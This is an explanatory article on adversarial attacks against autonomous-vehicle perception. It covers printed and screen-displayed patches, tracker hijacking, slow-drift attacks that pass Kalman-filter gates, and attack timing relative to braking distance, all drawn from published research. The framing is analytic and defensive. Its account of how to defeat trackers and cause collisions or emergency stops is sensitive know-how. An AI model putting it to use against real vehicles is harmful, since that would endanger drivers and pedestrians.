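# Why adversarial perturbations weaken inside autonomous systems

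## From sensor frames to vehicle motion

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a sensor input, chosen to make a learned model give a wrong output. In the textbook case, an attacker alters a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input the model receives in use, not the model or its training data. Researchers showed such attacks on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that gradient optimisation was an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

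An autonomous car, robot or drone acts on a stream of camera images, or frames. A model processes each frame, and its output passes through other programs, which may also use other sensors, before it affects the brakes or motors. The machine is heavy and takes time to change speed. An error in one frame often shrinks as it passes through these later modules or as time goes on, which is called attenuation. However, some of the same parts can preserve an error or make it larger.

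### Computed pixels and printed patterns

A digital perturbation changes an image's pixel values after the camera has taken it. An attacker with that access can compute a new perturbation for every frame. For video, NIST distinguishes sparse attacks, which perturb a few frames, from dense attacks, which perturb all of them. An attacker can also use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to.

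An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one area, such as a printed pattern on a sign, a road or a vehicle. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented patterns that an attacker could print and place anywhere in a classifier's view. The classifier ignored the other items in the scene and reported the class the attacker picked. The attacker needed no access to the camera's data and no advance knowledge of the lighting or the camera angle. Other researchers put stickers on road signs and later attacked object detectors. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attack has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes at once.

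Once the patch is up, its pattern is fixed, but its image grows from a few pixels to many as a car approaches, and the viewing angle changes. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) therefore examines where and when a patch works, not only whether it does. It defines a patch's operational envelope as the set of viewpoints, distances and other conditions under which that one fixed patch succeeds. Designers try to widen the envelope by optimising the pattern over many simulated sizes, angles and brightness levels. The same pattern still has to work for the whole approach, whereas an attacker who rewrites pixels can start afresh with each frame. A high success rate for digital perturbations is therefore weak evidence about how well a patch will work.

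Attacks on detectors also have different goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there.

### One turn of the loop

A car approaching a stop sign at 25 mph (11.2 m/s), with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, moves 0.56 m between frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same speed and frame rate to work out how the sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. In the classic modular design, a frame passes through the following stages.

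The detector, a neural network, receives the frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "stop sign". A detector that works on single frames has no memory, so its result for one frame does not affect its result for the next. Detection is part of perception, the stage that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and most attacks target this stage. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, and more than 86% of them concerned perception.

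The tracker receives the boxes and keeps a track for each object, a running record of its position and velocity. For every new frame, it predicts where each tracked object should appear, matches the boxes to those predictions and updates the tracks. Trackers usually predict and update with a Kalman filter, which corrects each prediction by a weighted share of the difference between the new measurement and the predicted one. The tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames (the hit count) and deletes it after R consecutive frames without a detection (the reserved age). Wang and colleagues give H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and H = 4 and R = 40 for a tracker from the research literature.

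The prediction module takes the tracks and estimates where each object will go next, which is trivial for a stop sign but not for a cyclist. Localization runs in parallel and works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. The planner takes these outputs and the route, and returns a trajectory, such as continuing ahead, changing lanes, or stopping at the line. The controller turns the trajectory into steering (lateral control) and throttle and brake (longitudinal control).

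The vehicle is the last stage, and it affects the result only through physical limits on how hard it can brake and how fast it can turn its wheels. After it moves, the camera takes the next frame from a new position and the detector runs again. This arrangement, in which the system's actions change what its sensors record next, is called a closed loop.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes ground robots and drones as sharing the general architecture of self-driving cars, except that the cars add object tracking and motion prediction. A robot without a tracker has one fewer place where a short error could die out. Timing also differs. A drone's innermost controllers can run 400 times a second and rely heavily on motion sensors, so they act many times between two camera frames.

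### Modules or a single policy

A learned driving policy replaces this fixed division of labour. In its narrowest form, one network receives camera images and returns steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the label "end-to-end" now covers much more. Many current systems still contain objects, maps or occupancy grids as intermediate steps, but they count as end-to-end because training adjusts the parts together to improve the final driving behaviour.

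In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied on modular designs and that end-to-end models were only for demonstration. That is no longer true. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that competitors of the robotaxi company Waymo increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems. Waymo objects to purely end-to-end systems, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's own commercial fleet also runs a model trained end to end.

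The fleet's design falls between a modular system and a pure policy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, but which also produces explicit objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories that the model proposes. It is easier to trace a perception error through a modular car, where one can read the tracker's deletion rule, than through a pure policy, where any smoothing or memory is somewhere in the network, if it exists at all.

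### What an attack has to achieve

Component-level success is the share of frames in which the attacked model gives the wrong output. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole machine does, such as a collision, a missed stop or a failed task. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a system-level failure as vehicle behaviour that violates functional or safety requirements, and treats a wrong model output as important only if it leads to such a failure. A wrong output may well not lead to one. Wang and colleagues found that stop-sign attacks caused no stop-sign violations in a simulated car, even though the best attacks hid the sign from the detector more than 70% of the time.

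The kind of test largely determines which of the two a researcher measures. An open-loop test runs on recorded data, so the system's outputs do not change later inputs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to walking into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to you. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what it encounters next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that real driving works the same way, since each scene a driver meets follows from the driver's earlier actions, including mistakes.

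Open-loop tests are common because they are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. Even without an attacker, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation across seven driving systems between how closely a system matched recorded trajectories and how well it drove in a simulator. Tests on recordings can overstate an attack's effect because they miss a car's recovery after one bad frame, or understate it because they miss a car drifting further off course with each bad frame.

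### One missed detection, and forty

Suppose the stop sign stands at the stop line, and the detector has found it in every frame so far but now misses one. With R = 6, the track survives and the tracker fills in the sign's predicted position, so the planner still has a sign to stop for. The car has moved 0.56 m, and its motion is the same as it would have been without the miss.

A single miss matters a little more before the track exists. With H = 4, a miss after three detections resets the count to zero, so the track appears four frames late, when the car is 2.2 m closer to the line. This delay is harmless unless the sign came into view very late.

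Forty misses in a row last two seconds and cover 22.4 m at constant speed. With R = 6, the tracker deletes the sign after 3.4 m. For the other 34 frames, the planner has no sign unless a map or other record supplies one. Whether the car then crosses the line without stopping depends on where the misses occur. At a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which Wang and colleagues use as a safe value, a car at this speed needs about 18 m to stop. At 6.0 m/s², their maximum, it needs about 10 m.

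If the forty misses begin 60 m from the line, the detector finds the sign again at about 38 m, a new track exists by 35 m, and the car stops normally. If they begin at 30 m, the detector finds the sign again when the car is under 8 m from the line, too late to stop even with full braking. With R = 40 instead of R = 6, the track in this second case lasts until the fortieth miss, and by then the car has been braking for about a second.

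### What can become of an error

These cases already contain several of the possible fates of a perception error. A fuller list, for false detections and wrong positions as well as misses:

- A module rejects it. A false sign that appears in two frames never reaches a hit count of four, so the tracker creates no track and the planner never receives the sign.
- It averages out. If the detector puts the sign a metre too far away in one frame and a metre too near in the next, a Kalman filter takes only a share of each deviation and the estimate hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues give this correction of brief faults as a reason why some attacks must persist over many frames.
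- Timing makes it irrelevant. The miss happens while the car still has plenty of room, or so late that the car could no longer have stopped anyway.
- Another source overrules it. A laser scanner (lidar) or radar can still register a car or a pedestrian that the camera model has missed, and a map can record where a stop line is. Combining several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion.
- Later frames correct it. The car begins to brake for an obstacle that is not there, the false detection ends as the view changes, and the car picks up speed again. This one leaves a trace in the motion, though perhaps only a slight jerk.
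- Memory holds it. A long reserved age carries a real sign through a gap in detection, but it does the same for a false sign. With R = 40, a false track outlives its last detection by two seconds.
- It grows. Prediction extends an error in position or speed into the future, so a false object at medium distance can turn into a predicted conflict close to the car, and the planner brakes hard. The loop itself can do this too. *AD²* (2026) makes the point that each output affects later inputs, so that errors can cascade. A learned policy that has strayed from its path may face views that were rare in its training, and then err again.

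The effect of an error on the vehicle therefore depends on much more than its size. Zhang and colleagues grade errors by their intensity, but also by how precisely the attacker controls them, how many frames they last and how far from the vehicle they take effect. Direction matters too, since the car stops short if it perceives a sign 3 m too near and crosses the line if it perceives the sign 3 m too far away. Attacks with the same success rate can also differ in how long their errors last. Suppose a hiding attack works in 20 of 40 frames, a component-level success of 50%. If it works in every other frame, the tracker never deletes a track with R = 6. If the 20 missed detections are consecutive, the tracker deletes the sign before a third of them have occurred.

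## Tracking and filtering across frames

Pairing a single-frame detector with a separate tracker is usually called tracking by detection. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) described a very plain tracker of this kind, SORT. Many later trackers refine the same loop.

### The tracking loop

For each object, SORT stores the position, area and shape of its box in the image, and how fast the position and area are changing. With every new frame it takes five steps, which the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) sets out as pseudocode:

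1. Predict. The tracker moves each stored box forward by one frame, on the assumption that the object keeps its present speed.
2. Match. It compares every predicted box with every detected box by their overlap, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists at the lowest total cost, picks the pairs, and the tracker rejects any pair whose overlap is below a minimum.
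3. Update. Where a track has a match, the tracker corrects it with the new box and sets its count of missed frames to zero.
4. Delete. Where a track has no match, the tracker keeps the predicted position and adds one to the count. When the count reaches the reserved age R, it deletes the track.
5. Create. A box that matches no track starts a provisional one, which becomes a full track once the object has reached the hit count H.

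Designers choose how long a tracker can maintain a track from predictions alone. Bewley and colleagues deleted a track after one missed frame, partly because real objects change speed and the predictions soon become inaccurate. Their tracker's extension, Deep SORT, allowed 30 missed frames and treated new tracks as tentative for three frames (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017, *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*). In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues used H for the number of frames an object must be detected to gain a track, and R for the number it must be missed to lose one. They followed a rule from earlier tracking research that sets H to a fifth of the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, H is 6 and R is 60, so an object gains a track after 0.2 seconds of detection and loses it after two seconds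 without detection. Jia and colleagues note that deployed systems usually use smaller values, and they also tested H = 2 and R = 5.

### How long the detector has to fail

Suppose the system already tracks an object and drops the track after R = 60 consecutive frames without a detection. A hiding attack then has to succeed in 60 frames in a row, because one detection resets the count to zero. Jia and colleagues express this as a required success rate of over 98%. An attack that succeeds in 59 of 60 frames has a rate of 98.3%, but the track still survives. The best road test they cite reached 72%.

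The percentage understates how hard this is. Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds in any one frame, and assume for now that the frames are independent. Let Eₖ be the expected number of frames until the first run of k successes. To get k in a row, the attacker first needs k − 1 in a row and then one more frame. With probability 1 − p, that frame fails and the count starts again from zero. Therefore

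Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ, or Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p.

Since E₀ = 0, repeating this r times gives

Eᵣ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ = (1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p)pʳ).

The table shows the expected number of frames for several run lengths.

| Misses needed in a row (r) | p = 0.70 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.5 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 25 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 148,000 | 226 | 42 |
| 60 | 6.6 billion | 5,555 | 118 |

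At 30 frames a second, 6.6 billion frames take about seven years and 118 frames take about four seconds. With R = 5, the attack that succeeds 70% of the time needs about half a second. A tracker with a short reserved age, such as the six frames in Baidu Apollo, therefore gives much less protection against an attack of ordinary strength.

The hit count is much easier for an attack to overcome. When H = 6, an appearing attack needs only six false detections in a row, which takes 25 frames on average at p = 0.70, provided the false boxes overlap from frame to frame. The hit count also helps a hiding attack that works from the moment the object comes into view. If the detector finds the object in only 30% of frames, it takes about 1,960 frames, over a minute, to get six detections in a row. The 98% requirement thus applies only to an object that already has a track.

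### Hits and misses come in runs

These figures all assume that frames are independent. But consecutive images of a patch are nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

Detectors can miss an object for many frames in a row even without an attacker. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, recorded the misses of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, during ten minutes of simulated driving. Their own attack typically hid a pedestrian for 14 consecutive frames and a vehicle for 48, which they report was within the 99th percentile of the natural streaks of misses. They counted any box with less than 60% overlap as a miss, so the tracker would still have matched some of the boxes counted as natural misses.

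The strength of an attack also varies with the situation. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a component to predict from the vehicle's estimated state how well their attack would work at that moment, and to withhold the attack when it was unlikely to work well.

An attack reaches 60 successful frames in a row much sooner if its successes cluster in runs. Suppose it still succeeds in 70% of frames, but in runs averaging 30 frames, separated by gaps averaging 13. If each frame in a run has the same chance of being its last, about one run in seven lasts at least 60 frames. The expected wait falls from 6.6 billion frames to about 275, or nine seconds.

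An attacker who can alter every frame does not have to rely on chance to fool the detector several frames in a row. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, perturbed 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated maps and passed the resulting boxes to four trackers, including SORT and Deep SORT. They scored the results with HOTA, which combines how accurately the system detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With the newer YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. For a given detector, the trackers' final scores were within about two points of each other, so the choice of tracker hardly mattered. Because HOTA includes detection accuracy, part of the drop comes directly from the detector's errors. The test did not involve a planner or a moving car.

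Tracking still helped in parts of the same experiment. The attack built up over successive frames and had little effect on tracking at first, while false boxes were still rare. A universal perturbation did less damage than one computed for each frame. Most of its false detections were birds or chairs, which a system that tracks vehicles often filters out.

### What the Kalman filter does with a wrong position

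A detection can also be present but in the wrong place. The Kalman filter then determines how far the track follows it. For a single quantity, such as an object's distance, the update is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

The gain K is between 0 and 1. It equals P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the prediction and N is the variance the designer expects in the detector's measurements. If the designer expects a noisy detector, K is small and the filter relies mostly on its own prediction.

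Suppose K = 0.5 and the detector places a stationary object 1 m too far away in one frame. The estimate is wrong by 0.5 m, and correct measurements reduce this to 0.25 m, 0.125 m and so on. With K = 0.2, the first error is 0.2 m, but it fades more slowly, to 0.16 m and then 0.13 m. In both cases the errors from that frame on add up to 1 m, the same as the original error, because K + K(1 − K) + K(1 − K)² + … = 1. The filter makes the error smaller in any one frame but spreads it over more frames.

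A constant offset passes through the filter in full. If every frame places the object 1 m too far away, the estimate closes a fraction K of the remaining gap each frame until it is also 1 m too far away. The filter compares each measurement only with its own prediction, and after a few frames the prediction contains the same offset.

Real trackers also estimate velocity, which they need to predict the next position. Suppose a filter runs at 30 frames a second with a gain of 0.5 for position and 0.1 for velocity, where the velocity gain applies to movement per frame. A 1 m error in one frame then shifts the position by 0.5 m and the velocity by 0.1 m per frame, or 3 m/s. The velocity error is more troublesome because it moves the next prediction further from the truth.

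If the next detections are correct and the tracker matches them, the filter recovers quickly. Let e be the position error and v the velocity error per frame. Each correct frame changes them to

e′ = 0.5(e + v) and v′ = v − 0.1(e + v).

The position error falls from 0.5 m to 0.30, 0.17 and then 0.09 m. The velocity error falls from 3 m/s to 1.2 and then 0.2 m/s, overshoots to about 0.6 m/s in the opposite direction, and dies out. The eigenvalues of this system are 0.7 ± 0.1i, with a magnitude of √0.5, so in the long run the error shrinks to about 0.71 times its size per frame. Ten frames later, the position is accurate to within 2 cm.

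However, the track recovers only if the tracker can match the next detections to it. Otherwise, the filter makes no corrections and the track keeps its false velocity of 3 m/s. With R = 60, the track can continue for two seconds, drifting about 6 m from the object's true path.

### Gates, and errors that pass them

A gate discards measurements that are too far from the prediction. SORT's minimum overlap is a simple gate. Deep SORT adds a statistical gate that measures the distance in standard deviations of the predicted position (the Mahalanobis distance), so a half-metre error may pass when the filter's estimated uncertainty is large and fail when it is small. Deep SORT limits the squared distance to 9.4877, which 95% of genuine measurements should satisfy if the errors are Gaussian. If only one of the four measured quantities is wrong, and the errors are uncorrelated, that quantity can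 be off by about 3.1 standard deviations before the gate rejects the measurement.

Gates stop large, sudden errors. A false box on the other side of the road cannot pull an existing track towards it and has to start its own track, which takes H frames. But the statistical gate widens while a track coasts, because the prediction becomes more uncertain with every missed frame. Wojke and colleagues noticed that, as a result, the Mahalanobis distance favours the more uncertain track when two tracks compete for one detection. They therefore had the tracker match recently seen tracks first.

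A slow drift passes a gate easily. If the detector's error grows by 3 cm per frame to one side, the gap between prediction and detection in the filter above reaches about 4.4 cm in the third frame, then shrinks towards zero as the filter's speed estimate approaches the false sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. After two seconds the track is 1.8 m from the object, although every measurement was within a few centimetres of its prediction.

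Jha and colleagues built an attack on this weakness. They observe that a Kalman filter normally assumes measurement errors average to zero, and YOLOv3's ordinary position errors fit a Gaussian distribution. Their attack, which requires access to the camera's image stream, pushes the box in one direction by no more than one standard deviation of that ordinary error. It generally took 4 to 20 frames to move the track to the intended place, then kept it on the false path for the rest of the attack.

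### Hijacking a track

A tracker's stored state can also prolong a very short detection error. Jia and colleagues describe an attack they call tracker hijacking, which removes an object's true bounding box for a few frames and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The false box is close enough to match the existing track, which takes on a false velocity. By the time the detector recovers, the track has moved too far for the true box to match it.

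This leaves the system with two errors. The old track continues without an object for up to R frames, or two seconds at the settings above. The real object has no track until the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, which takes another 0.2 seconds.

The filter from the previous example shows why a few frames can be enough. Suppose the tracked car is 1.8 m wide and the tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.25 to match a box to its prediction. For boxes of equal height, a sideways shift of s metres leaves an overlap of (1.8 − s)/(1.8 + s). A false box 1 m from the prediction has an overlap of 0.29, so the tracker accepts it. The next prediction is then 0.6 m from the real car, an overlap of 0.5. If the attack stops here, the tracker matches the true box and the error fades as before. If instead a second false box appears 1 m beyond the new prediction, the following prediction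 is 1.3 m from the real car. The overlap is then 0.16, so the tracker rejects the true box and the track moves away at 6 m/s.

Jia and colleagues tested the idea on 20 clips picked by hand from 100 random clips of a public driving dataset. In ten of them, they tried to move a parked vehicle's track into the path of the car with the camera. In the other ten, they tried to move the track of a vehicle ahead out of the way. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real object to any existing track once the attack had stopped.

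On average, hijacking took two to three consecutive frames. It succeeded nearly every time with three attacked frames, and in 50% or 30% of cases with one, depending on how much measurement noise the Kalman filter allowed for. An existing patch attack that only hid the object succeeded in at most about 25% of cases when it hid the object for fewer than R frames. Even those successes had little to do with deletion. The camera car sometimes changed direction while the object was hidden, so the old prediction no longer fitted when the object reappeared.

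The Kalman filter's benefit depends on what the attacker knows and can control, in particular whether the attacker can place a false box precisely or only remove the true one. The tracker withstood most of the attacks that only hid the object, but it failed against an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the tracker. *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2021) therefore draws too broad a conclusion when it says the filter did not make the system more robust. It bases that conclusion on the result that an attack on the tracker needed no more frames than an attack on the detector alone.

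### From recorded clips to a real car

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ControlLoc*, object that the 2019 evaluation specified the false boxes by hand instead of using a patch to make the detector produce them. When they reproduced the patch method from the 2019 paper's appendix, it succeeded in 20.69% of digital tests and in none of their physical ones. The near-100% figure is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could have produced the three wrong boxes on a road, although it is good evidence of how a tracker responds to them.

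The same group had published an early version of their method in 2023, in *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking*. They attacked two frames in each of ten clips and succeeded in 90% of cases with YOLOv3 and 80% with Apollo's camera detector. They had not yet tried the method on a real vehicle.

*ControlLoc* first searches for the most effective patch position on the back of the target vehicle, then optimises the pattern so that one displaced bounding box remains and the true one disappears. A printed pattern cannot produce these two effects one after the other within a few frames, as the attack requires, so the physical version uses a screen. The road tests used a 32-inch monitor showing an advertisement with four altered frames, one to shift the box and three to hide the vehicle. The patch only needs to work briefly, at one point of the approach.

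Ma and colleagues tested the attack on recorded data against combinations of four detectors and four trackers. It had an average success rate of 98.1%, with 2.8 attacked frames per success. The rate was lowest against Apollo's tracker, at 96.9%. They then filmed the screen from a moving car in 72 physical scenarios that varied the lateral position, light and background, with five videos of each. The attack succeeded in 79% of these tests, with rates of 87% under cloud, 77% in sun and 73% at night. It succeeded more often at moving a vehicle's track into the car's path (87.0%) than out of it (70.5%).

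To estimate the system-level effect, they injected the track displacements from the physical tests into Apollo in a driving simulator. The paper's abstract lists collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, but its detailed results list 72.1% and 82.9%. Both sets of rates describe what Apollo does once a track is hijacked and exclude attempts in which the screen fails to hijack one.

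Even then, the attack can fail because of timing. At 10 km/h it was often unsuccessful, and Ma and colleagues explain that a slow car may not reach the vehicle ahead before the effect ends. At high speed, the car may pass a parked vehicle before its false track has moved far enough to trigger the brakes. Timing also mattered in Jha and colleagues' tests with Apollo, where their attack caused crashes in 52.6% of runs when its start was deliberately timed and in 5.1% when it started at random.

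### Why a shorter memory is not a simple fix

Lowering R to 5 would cut the time a hijacked track lasts, at 30 frames a second, from two seconds to a sixth of a second. But hijacking would be no harder, since Jia and colleagues needed two to three frames at every setting they tried. The tracker would also lose much of its protection against ordinary hiding attacks, which at p = 0.70 would need about 17 frames instead of billions.

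The same trade-off exists without an attacker. On a pedestrian-tracking benchmark, people's tracks changed identity 1,423 times with SORT but only 781 times with Deep SORT, which has a 30-frame memory and also compares appearance. Deep SORT also missed fewer people, but its false positives rose to 12,852 from SORT's 8,698. Wojke and colleagues attribute many of these to the long memory, which let stray detections on static scenery join existing tracks.

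Another defence is to check whether the resulting motion is plausible. PercepGuard tests whether an object moves as its class should, so it can flag a "person" who moves like a car. *ControlLoc* evaded it in 98.8% of cases, because a hijacked car track still moves like a car. PhySense also considers an object's attributes and its interactions with other objects, and the attack evaded it in 89.16% of cases. Ma and colleagues could not use a third defence, VOGUES, because it raised false alarms in 95% of normal cases when handling several objects at once.

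Cleaning up the images would not remove the weakness either, because a tracker can follow the wrong object even when the detector is right in every frame. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), Wang, Man and colleagues confused trackers without altering any image. In their simulations, a person or vehicle moved in a way that broke the tracker's constant-speed assumption while close to another, and the tracker passed the first one's identity to the second. This worked every time against SORT and up to 93% of the time against five newer trackers. Simplified movements that a person could perform succeeded in up to 45% of real-world trials.

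Ma and colleagues suggest handling tracks that have no current match more strictly, for example by attaching a confidence score to each. A planner could then give less weight to a vehicle last detected a second ago than to one just detected. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that it would have to avoid adding false alarms and misses in normal driving. A real car hidden behind a truck for a second also leaves a track with no match, and the planner still has to account for it.

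## Distance, viewing angle and the braking point

Since the system tracks objects over time, an attack must work in many frames in a row. The car's motion makes this harder because each frame shows the pattern from a different position. In 2017, researchers publicly disagreed about whether this was enough to make attacks on road signs harmless.

### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested whether attacks on stop signs still work at a greater distance, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attack methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-size sign. At 0.5 m, the detector YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it found 27% of the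 altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The attack's effect had almost disappeared, but the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent.

Lu and colleagues also drove a car towards altered prints fixed to a real stop sign. In one case the detector misclassified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. Otherwise its results were much the same for altered and unaltered prints. They concluded that a pattern works only from a small range of distances, and that a majority vote over recent frames would therefore be enough to detect the sign.

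Ian Goodfellow, who wrote much of the early work on adversarial examples, told Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, his frequent co-author, expected a more sophisticated attacker to design the pattern for several angles. OpenAI published such patterns within days. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile: enlarging one altered photograph of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough to restore the correct label. A sign 30 m away appears that much larger after a car drives 6 cm towards it. But when Athalye optimised a picture over many random sizes, rotations and positions at once, it fooled the classifier under all of them.

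In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues extended the method to solid objects and named it Expectation Over Transformation. They photographed a 3D-printed turtle from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

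Both of these replies concerned classifiers, as did the work of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Their black and white stickers on a stop sign fooled a classifier in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors on the same videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Lu and colleagues pointed out that the classifier had received each sign already cropped and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign first, and its bounding boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern also has to work when the sign is off-centre in the box.

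By December the same group had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made three patterns that all worked when pasted into video. Once printed, only the most extreme pattern worked at all reliably, and its success depended on the surroundings. The detector found a bright print of this pattern in 1 of 35 frames when there were trees behind the print, but in 22 of 24 frames at close range against the sky. The group concluded that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign.

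Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their stickers to YOLOv2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. In outdoor video filmed from 30 feet (9 m) away and closer, the stickers hid the sign in 63.5% of frames. The original claim that changing views defeat these attacks was therefore too strong. But a car travelling at 25 mph needs more than 9 m to stop, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their attack could affect a complete driving system.

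### How a sign grows in the image

In a simple (pinhole) camera, light from the sign passes through one point and lands on the sensor behind it. The sign and its image form two similar triangles. If the sign is L wide and D away, and the image is s wide at a focal length f behind the point, then s/f = L/D, so

s = fL/D.

Halving the distance doubles the sign's width in the image. The values in the table are for a sign 0.75 m wide that stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

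| Distance | Width in the image | Angle between the road and the line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 17 pixels | 4° |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 6° |
| 20 m | 38 pixels | 9° |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 17° |
| 5 m | 150 pixels | 31° |

At 45 m, any detail in the pattern narrower than about 4 cm is smaller than a pixel. As the car gets close, the sign moves towards the edge of the image, and its apparent shape changes unless it faces squarely down the road.

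The frames are not spread evenly over these sizes. Suppose the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v while the camera takes η frames a second. After F frames, the remaining distance is D = D₀ − vF/η. Replacing D with fL/s and solving for F gives

F = (η/v)(D₀ − fL/s), and therefore dF/ds = ηfL/(vs²).

The number of frames captured for each pixel the sign grows therefore falls as 1/s², where s is the sign's size in pixels. At 25 mph and 20 frames a second, the sign takes 45 frames to grow from 15 to 30 pixels, 22 to grow from 30 to 60, and 11 to grow from 60 to 120. A braking car captures more frames as it nears the sign, but by then it has already responded to it.

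Wang and colleagues derived this result to criticise earlier attacks, which drew the sign sizes in their training views evenly from a range. With a range of 15 to 150 pixels, the sign is smaller than 30 pixels in only 11% of the training views, compared with 56% of the frames in a real approach at constant speed. The optimisation therefore concentrates on large, close views, which make up a small part of the drive.

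Later work confirms that attacks work only within a limited and often asymmetric range of viewpoints. In *AdvScene*'s tests, larger patches generally succeeded more often, but patches of every size weakened outside favourable distances and angles. Because a car passes a sign on only one side, moving the camera one way from the best viewpoint can weaken the attack more than moving it the other way. Distance sometimes matters more than angle. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested small printed signs on classifiers and found similar success at different angles but less at greater distances.

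### Which frames can still change the outcome

The critical range is the part of an approach in which a perception error can still change the outcome. It ends at the minimum braking distance from the sign, which is v²/(2a) for a car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a. If the car first detects the sign inside this distance, it cannot stop in time. An attack that hides the sign only inside this distance is also too late to matter, provided the car has already begun to brake.

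| Speed | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² | At 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph | 36 m | 20 m |

The far end of the distance range depends on the detector and the tracker, and beyond it the system has time to recover from a miss. Wang and colleagues place the far end roughly at the distance where the detector starts to detect an unaltered sign.

In the running example of a car at 25 mph, deleting a track with R = 40 takes about 22 m of unbroken misses. The track must be deleted before the braking point, so the misses must begin at least 33 m from the line if the car can brake fully, or 41 m if it brakes gently. With R = 6, they can begin as close as 14 m or 22 m. The attack also fails if the detector finds the sign in four consecutive frames between the deletion and the braking point, because the tracker will then create a new track.

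A long reserved age helps only if the sign already has a track. At higher speeds, the braking point is farther from the sign, where the sign appears small and the detector may only just be starting to find it. At that distance, the attack only has to prevent the first few consecutive detections needed to start a track.

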